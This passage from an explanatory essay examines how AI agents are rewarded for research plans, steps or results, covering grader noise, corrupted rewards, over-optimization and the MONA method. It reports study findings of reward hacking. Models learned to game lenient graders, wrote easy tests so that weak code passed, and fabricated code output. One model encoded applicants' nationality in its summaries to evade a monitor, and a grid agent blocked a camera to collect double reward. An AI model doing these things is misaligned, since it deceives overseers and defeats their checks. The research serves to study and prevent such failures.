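The first range is based on Wang and colleagues. When records were available, their rank correlations ran from 0.62 for reinforcement learning on code to 0.90 for pretraining a small language model. Without records, the correlations for the same five projects were 0.43 to 0.62. In Zheng and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered 66.9% of pairs correctly for language tasks, 59.3% for images and 57.4% for data science, which correspond to r values of 0.51, 0.29 and 0.23. The second range stops below Opus 5.5's r of 0.70 because that value might be about 0.57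 without the ideas meant to fail.

The range for open-ended ideas is the least certain. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, the correlations between expected and actual effectiveness were 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, and the study was too small to rule out much higher values. The range also applies only among ideas from the same kind of author, human or AI, because reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones and the noise model can't describe that kind of bias.

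All five ranges assume that the plans differ as much as those in the studies. If the true effects of an agent's ten proposals have half as much variance and the grader's errors stay the same, the ratio of noise to signal doubles and an r of 0.35 falls to about 0.26.

The conversions also assume roughly normal scores and results. That assumption fits poorly for ventures and some research, where a few projects produce most of the value. Suppose 6% of plans become big successes, like the share of startups that returned more than five times the investment. If success depends on a normally distributed underlying quality, choosing the best-scored of ten plans raises the chance of a big success from 6% to about 8% at an r of 0.09, 14% at 0.35 and 28% at 0.70. The average gain could be large, but most of the chosen plans would still not be big successes. An r measured on raw returns would also be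 unreliable, because one or two extreme successes could change it a lot.

A grader can also rank plans well overall and still miss the best ones. Wang and colleagues had several methods choose 3 of 16 ways to make a language model run faster. Given past records, Opus 5's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the results, compared with 0.62 for a simple method based on the most similar past experiments. But the best of Opus 5's three choices fell short of the best available option by an average of 2.53 tokens per second, compared with 1.62 for the simple method.

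Errors are more dangerous when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a grader badly misreads one plan in a thousand and gives it an enormous score. The chance that a misread plan wins is 1% among ten plans and 98% among 4,000.

Theoretical work supports this distinction. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers errors that are independent of true value and have light tails, as normal errors do. It proves that if true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of plans above a score threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that harder selection weakens the correlation between score and true value only very slowly when errors are normal, but can make it negative when errors follow a power law, which has heavy tails.

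Whether the errors are independent of true value also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives an example in which the highest-scoring plans have the lowest true value. In such a case, an r measured on ordinary plans could still be fairly high, because the failure appears only among extreme scores.

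## What happens when an agent is trained on scores for its plans?

An agent trained on scores for its plans learns whatever the grader consistently rewards, including the grader's mistakes. A consistent error that is nearly harmless in a single choice can dominate the agent's plans after enough training.

Suppose proposals that include a large human evaluation are no better than others, but a grader scores them 0.2 points higher on average. The standard deviation is 1 point for true quality and 3 points for the grader's random errors. In a comparison of one proposal of each kind, the one with the human evaluation wins only about 52% of the time, so the bias hardly matters. Across 10,000 scored proposals, half of each kind, the random errors nearly cancel and the 0.2-point gap is about three times its standard error, so training will usually teach the agent to include a large human evaluation.

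The effect also compounds. Suppose the agent proposes a human evaluation in 10% of its plans. If each update multiplies the odds of that proposal by 1.02, the share will rise to about 85% after 200 updates.

### Experiments with corrupted rewards

Problems with known answers let researchers add errors to a correct reward and watch what happens. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In their basic model, a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but the grader randomly accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. Then

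average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × correct reward.

The advantage formula subtracts the group's average, so the first a drops out. This leaves the correct signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. If the grader flips 40% of all rewards, the signal shrinks to a fifth of its size. At 50% the signal is zero, and above that training makes the model worse.

Some models can learn despite a lot of this noise. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. If half of a model's answers are correct, flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a correlation of 0.2 between reward and correctness, which is within the range estimated for grant applications. Training can therefore still work with that much noise, as long as the noise is random.

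These results may make noisy rewards look less harmful than they are. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped only 30% of its rewards. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same problems when its rewards were completely random. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the problems before, or training may have brought out skills it already had.

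Errors that match a model's own mistakes are harder to average out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones that the model itself had given. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more answers, and they found no safe level of error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most common wrong answers and found little harm in most settings with up to 30% of answers replaced, so the damage depends on the model and the subject. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that a wrong answer in the key can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives that answer and is rewarded for it; otherwise the model learns nothing from the question.

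In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested grader errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the models' accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

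The model put "Certainly" at the start of its answers and mostly kept doing correct arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues explain this difference using "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a correct grader would give to answers containing the trigger. If it is negative and the trigger is already common, training reinforces bad answers and accuracy collapses. If it is positive, the model improves until every answer contains the trigger, then stalls because all answers get the full reward and there are no differences left to learn from.

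The grader's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much it would harm the models. One grader accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, and training stalled. A stricter grader accepted near misses on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. The models trained with it still ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to err consistently in that direction. Similarly, a grader's accuracy on ordinary plans could be a poor predictor of how well it will work in training.

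Language models used as graders have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader tended to accept answers that merely began like careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for giving graders known biases. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment of this kind in which models began to exploit six of eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two.

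### Over-optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard study of this problem in 2022. They used a large reward model, a model trained to score text, as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

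Training an agent on scores for its plans favors plans that the grader overrates, as happens when a company picks the best-scored plan from a fixed list of ten. Training also leads the agent to write more plans like the overrated ones. More of its plans then have flaws that the grader misses, and the correlation between scores and results measured on the original plans no longer applies.

### Rewards based on published papers

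Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans without carrying out any of them. First, Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, reads a published paper and drafts up to three research goals, each with 15 grading criteria and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best of the goals. Machine learning papers supplied 6,872 goals for training.

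The model being trained, a version of Qwen3-30B, receives only the goal and writes eight plans. A frozen copy of the original model then grades them. The copy can grade plans better than it could write them because it also receives the criteria and the paper's solution. For each criterion, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost, and marks the criterion as met only if it finds no violation. The reward is the share of criteria met.

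In tests with a smaller model, both the criteria and the guidelines mattered. Claude judged that the untrained model's plans met 12.0% of the criteria and the trained model's plans met 29.7%. Without the paper's own criteria, the trained model reached 20.9%, and without the guidelines, it reached 19.8%.

The small model's plans scored higher than the summaries of the published papers' own solutions, which met 24.1% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details. The reward therefore depends a lot on how fully a plan describes the work, so a model can learn to write fuller descriptions without finding better approaches.

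To test the larger model, 25 machine learning experts compared plans it wrote before training with plans it wrote after, covering 100 research goals with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model's plans won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear they were to follow, and 36.4% on feasibility.

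Three stronger language models also judged the plans. Their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If there are two options and each is chosen equally often, that means agreeing about 65% of the time.

Over-optimization appeared during training. The frozen copy's scores rose throughout, but after about step 120 Claude's scores for the same plans stopped rising with them. Later plans contained superfluous details, which may have inflated the scores from the frozen copy, the weaker grader. On cost and effort, the frozen copy rated later plans as more efficient, while Claude rated them as less efficient.

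Goel and colleagues chose the version from step 100 for this reason, but the experts still judged its plans less feasible. Stopping early can keep over-optimization from getting worse, but a bias present from the start will already have had an effect.

In 73.4% of comparisons, experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better results, but nobody carried out the plans to check. Similar forecasts in the execution study proved too generous to AI ideas. The trained model's plans had also become more complex, which can make a plan more impressive to read but harder to carry out. The study gives good evidence that training made plans more appealing to experts, but it did not test whether the plans work better.

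### Weak graders and incomplete criteria

A reward based on criteria can fail because the grader misapplies the criteria or because they leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three leading models check the results.

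Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the model's apparent new gains came from the grader's mistakes. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement.

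Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the same family as Goel and colleagues' grader. In medicine, it gave credit that the checkers would have refused in 37.1% of its verdicts, and refused credit that the checkers would have given in only 1.0%. Goel and colleagues had noticed such leniency and told their grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, so their grader's error rate was probably lower.

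A better grader didn't make up for incomplete criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who used the criteria preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader, but judges who compared the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of questions. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria for research plans could have the same effect if they reward every extra control and comparison without accounting for the time these take.

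### Criteria that give away their answers

Criteria can also fail by restating the research goal. In an example from Goel and colleagues, the goal asks for a "fully automated" framework, and one criterion is that the framework must be fully automated. An agent could meet that criterion by copying the phrase into its plan.

In *PaperGym*, Wang and colleagues measured how common this is by asking a language model which criteria it could infer from each research question alone. It could infer 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning data and 34.1% in their data from a wider range of subjects.

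A criterion that repeats a requirement from the question can still be useful, because a plan that ignores the requirement is a bad one. But a grader may wrongly give credit to a plan that promises to meet the requirement without explaining how. Goel and colleagues' guidelines against vague plans should prevent some of this if the grader applies them strictly.

*PaperGym* reduces the overlap by taking the question from each paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. Only 3.7% of the resulting criteria could be inferred from the question. In training, a copy of the model that is given the criteria first guides the learner word by word, and then the criteria are used to compute the reward. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on five tests from 33.7 to 38.6, compared with 35.9 when the criteria were used only for the reward.

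To isolate the effect of the data, Wang and colleagues trained the same small model separately on their questions and on another science collection. In three-way comparisons, an automated judge picked the plan from the model trained on *PaperGym* 58.1% of the time, the one from the model trained on the other collection 28.2%, and the one from the untrained model 13.7%. The evidence is somewhat circular because one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria, measured the overlap and scored the five tests. Like Goel and colleagues, the team did not carry out the plans.

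### Rewards based on predicted citations

Some researchers instead reward ideas for their expected influence. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to read a research goal and an idea and predict which of five levels of citations per year the paper would reach. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the actual levels. They then used these predictions to train a second model to propose ideas. After this training, a majority vote judged 51.7% of its ideas more impactful than a published idea for the same goal, up from 30.7%. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) similarly uses citations to train a judge to pick the better of two papers, then uses the judge to guide a model that proposes ideas.

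The correlation of 0.76 is less useful for training than it looks, because much of the variation in citations comes from differences between topics. In training, the reward compares four ideas for the same goal, and so on the same topic. Each paper supplied only one goal and one idea, so the predictor's data never included two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes, and it is unknown how well the predictor can tell such ideas apart. The improvement is also in estimated impact, not actual citations.

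A grader trained on past papers can also learn clues that have little to do with quality. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, trained two small models to score research ideas. The better one picked the idea from the more-cited paper in 72.4% of pairs, and the idea from the accepted paper over the rejected one in 67.8%. When one idea came from a human paper and the other from a language model, the two graders matched the experts' choice 98% and 100% of the time. These scores suggest that the graders had partly learned to recognize which ideas came from people, since their training data included many such pairs. That would do little harm when choosing among ideas from one source, but an agent trained on the graders' scores could raise its reward by imitating the way human ideas read.

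### Predicted results with a few real ones

A grader can predict the result of a machine learning experiment, and developers can run some of the experiments to check the predictions. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train agents that enter data science competitions. A frozen copy of the agent's starting model reads the code of a finished solution and predicts its score, and this prediction replaces the real score as the reward.

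They write the predicted score as

predicted score = real score + bias + noise,

where the noise averages zero for any given solution. If B is the largest bias and σ the largest standard deviation of the noise, they prove that

shortfall from the best possible agent ≤ a term that shrinks with training + a multiple of B² + a multiple of σ².

The σ² term shrinks if each update is smaller, because the agent then averages over more scores before it changes much. The B² term depends on neither the size nor the number of updates, so more training can't remove it. The formula is a worst case, since a bias shared equally by every solution would do no harm.

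To reduce both errors, the team runs the solutions in about 10% of the groups and uses the real scores to make two corrections. One corrects for bias by fitting a curve that converts each predicted score into the real score that usually goes with it. For example, if solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 average 0.6 when run, the software replaces 0.8 with 0.6. It refits the curve at every step because the predictor's errors change as the agent does.

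The correction for noise gives groups with real scores more weight than groups with predicted ones. The weight is

1 + (current squared error of the predictions / their squared error at the end of a warm-up period).

Real groups therefore count twice as much as predicted ones at first. If the squared error doubles, real groups count three times as much. If the predictions become useless, the agent learns mainly from the real results.

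The table shows the agents' average percentile on the leaderboards of competitions that they had not trained on.

| Training | 4B agent | 9B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Real results only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and about 10% real results, uncorrected | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| The same mixture with both corrections | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Training on predictions alone gave the 4B agent about 70% of the improvement that real results did, using 30% of the computing time. Adding some real results without corrections helped only a little. With the corrections, the agent did slightly better than one trained entirely on real results, using about a third of the computing time. The theory gives reason to expect only equal performance. The advantage appeared at both agent sizes and on a second set of tasks, so it may be genuine, perhaps because a predicted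 score leaves out the luck of a single run.

Correcting the bias helped more than correcting the noise. On its own, the bias correction raised the 4B agent's score from 13.5 to 15.7, while the noise correction raised it to 14.9. But the bias correction can't put a solution with a lower predicted score ahead of one with a higher predicted score, because its curve can only rise or stay flat. It can fix predicted scores that are too high or too far apart. If the predictor gives long solutions higher scores than equally good short ones, though, the long ones will still get at least as much reward.

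### Updating the predictor as the agent changes

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, dealt with this problem by including records of 100 real experiments in the predictor's instructions. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. One real experiment can take 45 hours on an expensive processor, and a typical training run scores 25,600 proposals, so running them all would cost more than $16 million. Instead, GPT-6 Sol predicted the results before anyone had turned the proposals into code, so this is a plan-level reward in the strict sense.

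Three times during training, Lin and colleagues ran whichever of the agent's current proposals had the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records. The whole process used 200 real experiments, including the first 100.

They then tested the trained agent by carrying out its proposals on tasks it had not seen. For conventional language models, which write one word after another, they measured the error in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Before training, the agent's proposals increased the error by 7.9 on average. After training, they reduced it by 17.1, and the share of proposals that increased the error fell from 70% to 39%. The agent had learned to make better proposals than its grader, GPT-6 Sol, whose own proposals reduced the error by only 6.5.

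Late in training, the predictor put about 61% of pairs of proposals in the right order. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 and noise with nearly eight times the variance of the signal. The agent still kept improving because the errors were not consistently in the same direction.

When Lin and colleagues left the original 100 records unchanged, the predictor ordered 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. One change to the training of a model called NanoChat shows how this happened. The predictor predicted that the change would help, but it made the results worse. With the records unchanged, this change grew from 30% to 79% of the agent's proposals for NanoChat by step 64. In the version with updates, the first round of real experiments revealed the error, and the change's share fell to 8%.

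Running the top-rated proposals makes sense because they are the ones the predictor is most likely to have overrated and the agent is about to copy. With the same number of real experiments, the average gain was 17.1 when the team ran top-rated proposals, 14.8 when it added 100 other random experiments at the start, and 10.8 when it picked randomly from the agent's proposals. The last result is oddly low, and differences between training runs may explain part of it.

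This method is better at catching overrated ideas than underrated ones. If the predictor scores a good idea too low, nobody runs it, so the mistake never appears in the records and the agent learns to stop proposing it. Lin and colleagues add a small bonus for less common types of proposal, which may help, but running a few low-rated proposals would be a more direct check.

Egashira and colleagues also tested how often a biased grader needs correcting by switching to a perfect grader at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader for one step in ten was mostly enough when the bias had made training stall, but the models needed it every second step when the bias had made accuracy collapse. The number of real results an agent needs therefore depends on what its grader gets wrong, which developers may not know until they have run some of the plans. In medicine or business, those first results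 could take years.

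## Should agents be rewarded for the plan, the steps or the result?

Rewarding results works best when trying a plan uses few resources and does no harm, and the result is easy to measure. When mistakes are hard to undo, the case for rewarding only steps that an overseer approves in advance is stronger. But an agent trained that way depends on how well the overseer can foresee where each step leads.

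Suppose the company with ten proposed experiments lets its agent run one of them. It could reward the agent for a good proposal before the experiment, for each sensible step during it, or for the classifier's accuracy afterwards.

Accuracy is closest to what the company wants, and rewarding it lets the agent discover methods that no grader would have picked. But the reward arrives only after a day of computing, and a lucky random start can make a poor method look good. The agent may also raise accuracy by unwanted means. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, models proposed ways to train a small language model faster. Several times during early development, their changes gave the small model access to the words it was supposed to predict, and the team had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

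A person can see the score for a proposal or a step before deciding whether to go ahead. But the grader rewards what looks promising, so an agent can learn to make poor work look promising.

### Judging a decision by its result

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision itself. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

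Across seven pairs of cases like this, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The difference was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

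Psychologists call this error outcome bias. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is still informative about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, or when similar decisions recur and their results reveal the odds. An agent in training makes thousands of similar decisions, so its results can reveal the odds, but each one reveals very little. If one operation killed 8% of patients and another killed 12%, a hospital would have to perform each about 450 times before the expected difference in death rates was twice its standard error.

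Outcome bias is more of a problem for process rewards. If a grader sees the final result before scoring the agent's reasoning, the score may partly reflect that result, including any luck involved. Hiding the result until the grader has finished is a simple precaution, though the experiments on outcome bias tested people, not language models.

### Holding people to account

Employers face a similar choice between evaluating how people work and evaluating what they achieve. Many psychologists have favored evaluating the process. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which accountability for results made people's thinking worse, including a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared this kind of accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but gives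 no advice.

Later laboratory results were mixed. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), accountability for process led to better judgments on simple tasks than accountability for outcomes did, but not on complex tasks where clues have to be interpreted in combination. Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reported no benefit.

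Most of these experiments lasted a single session and involved little luck. Chang and colleagues instead ran a ten-month forecasting tournament in which 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. Everyone in the main comparison took the same 90-minute training course. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be evaluated on accuracy, process, or an equal mix of both.

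Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the person's explanations were and how well they applied the training.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score for the averages. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. The group evaluated on accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297, and the process group 0.330. Individual forecasters in the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones.

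Within each of the three groups, people who reported following the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. But the group with the strongest incentive to follow them was the least accurate. A habit associated with good results may lose that association once people or agents are rewarded for the habit itself.

The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. These changes were equally likely to help readers whichever group wrote the explanation, so the extra persuasion was useful to others. But it didn't make the writers better forecasters, and an agent rewarded for its reasoning might likewise improve its explanations more than its choices.

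Forecasting suits outcome rewards unusually well. The questions had clear answers, a wrong forecast harmed nobody, and participants could not make themselves look accurate by changing world events. Faster feedback may also explain part of the accuracy group's advantage, because it received scores about three times a month while the process group received them monthly.

### Accepting a plan before its results exist

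Scientists can influence their results, or at least which results they report, and they have an incentive to do so because journals have tended to prefer striking positive findings. Registered reports remove much of this incentive. Researchers submit their question and methods before doing the study, and reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the findings whatever they are. Reviewers later check only that the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly.

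The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 reviewers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers. Half of the comparison papers shared lead authors with the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, substantially so for the rigor of the methods and analysis but only slightly for the novelty of the question.

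The evidence is preliminary because researchers chose whether to use registered reports, and more careful researchers may be more likely to choose them. The reviewers also judged rigor by reading the papers, without repeating the studies. Still, registered reports let reviewers ask for a better design before the study is done.

Registered reports reward researchers for their plan, but researchers who don't carry it out as agreed lose the publication. Goel and colleagues' agent received its full reward for the plan alone. Adding a check on how the agent carries out the plan would discourage it from promising work it can't do, such as a large human evaluation. The reward would still not depend on whether the experiment succeeded.

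### Tolerating early failure

How soon a funder judges results and how severely it punishes failure can matter as much as whether it judges results at all. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of US biomedical research. A typical NIH grant pays for a specific project for three to five years, and scientists whose projects fail have trouble renewing it. HHMI appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, and usually renews them at least once. Those it drops receive two more years of funding while they look for other support.

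In Manso's model, the best way to encourage people to try unproven ideas is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success, and give prompt feedback so that they can abandon bad ideas quickly. People repeat what has worked before if early failure is penalized, and they may not try hard if success is never rewarded.

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated that HHMI's program increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI's scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

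The number of flops grew about as much as total output, so their share of all papers hardly changed, although the researchers see the flops as evidence of greater risk-taking. The share of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 40%, which is a clearer effect. HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, and it gave them money and prestige as well as time, so its tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference.

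The geneticist Mario Capecchi took such a risk without this protection. In 1980 NIH's reviewers liked two of the projects in his application but thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. NIH funded him but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and by 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. We rarely hear about scientists who ignored such advice and failed, so the story doesn't show that reviewers are usually wrong. But if NIH had forced Capecchi to drop the project, he would not have produced the result that proved its reviewers wrong.

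### Rewarding an agent's steps

The first experiments comparing process and outcome rewards for language models used mathematics problems. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, but more of those correct answers came from wrong reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one grader on labels for individual steps and another on final answers. The grader trained on steps was significantly better at picking correct solutions. Training it took 800,000 human labels, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks.

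Long tasks strengthen the case for step rewards because complete success becomes rare. If an agent gets each of 50 subtasks right 80% of the time, it completes all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts. When every attempt in a training group fails, all the outcome rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows that with outcome rewards, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length. One simulated task required more than 12 million attempts to produce one success.

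Developers often combine both rewards. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a language model judges each step several times, and

reward for a step = outcome of the whole task + average judgment of the step.

*RLAnything* (2026) reports that combining step rewards with outcome rewards consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that operate computers, play text games or write code. The judge in these systems sees what happened right after each step, such as the next screen, so it has more evidence than a judge that must predict the result. A click on the wrong button is often obvious at once, whereas a poor choice of experiment may not be apparent for days.

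Even with that help, some judges are inaccurate. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports tests of two small models on important actions from records of computer use, which people had labeled good or bad. The models agreed with the labels 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. With one set of instructions, they approved nearly three quarters of the bad actions. These figures imply a correlation with the human labels of about 0.16 to 0.26, no better than the estimates of how well grant reviewers predict results. Stronger models may do better, but judging a step is not necessarily easier than judging a plan.

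A judge that scores every step also gives an agent more chances to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which agents learn slowly when rewards are rare but tend to exploit the judge when they are too frequent.

### MONA

Rewarding each step doesn't by itself stop an agent from learning a harmful scheme that takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also earns credit for the rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn to take an innocent-looking step because it makes a later reward easier to get.

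Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods adjust an agent to maximize different quantities at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval.

After each step the agent takes, the overseer (a person or a model) estimates how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training then makes the step more or less likely based only on that estimate and the step's own reward, not on later rewards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful, so it gains nothing from setting up a scheme the overseer can't follow.

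The researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

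In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor didn't detect. Given two otherwise identical applications, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's with suspicion. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

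Both tasks had only two steps and needed little foresight. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were much the same. These experiments therefore show that cutting the link between steps can prevent a scheme, but they don't show how good an overseer's judgment has to be.

The third setting, a simple simulated grid, tests that more directly. The agent is meant to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the block going in. The agent can cheat by using one block to hide the hole from the camera, then pushing both blocks in for double the reward. The researchers first gave the agent perfect approval scores, then added increasing amounts of noise to them. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent could count real rewards.

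The agent did the task properly while counting only the current step when approval was accurate, but it needed to count real rewards further ahead when approval was noisy. If it counted too far ahead, it blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a setting that avoided both failure and cheating, but this relied on their knowing what cheating looked like. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA.

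An overseer's foresight is a kind of predictive validity, but nobody has yet measured how much foresight is needed for MONA to work on a realistic task.

The overseer has to foresee whether a step serves the real goal. The measured reward can differ from that goal, so predicting it accurately is not enough either. Farquhar and colleagues imagine asking a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so approve the scheme without the overseer understanding why.

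For the same reason, basing approval on actual consequences can bring the problem back. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summaries in a way that influenced the copy's decisions. So although mixing real results into a grader's predictions can correct the grader's biases, it also gives up some of MONA's protection.

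MONA also doesn't stop an agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. Rewarding a whole plan, but not its result, resembles MONA with one very large step. The agent has no reason to tamper with the experiment later, but it has a strong reason to write a persuasive plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. The researchers give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained this way wouldn't have learned to propose Capecchi's third project either. Because of this drawback, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, whose possible harms were limited, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Agents have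 become far more capable since then, which strengthens the case for using it.

### Training on executed ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tested the opposite approach, in which only results count. The two tasks were to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and to train a small language model to a given level of error faster. Models proposed ideas, a language model wrote the code for each, and the system ran hundreds of experiments in parallel.

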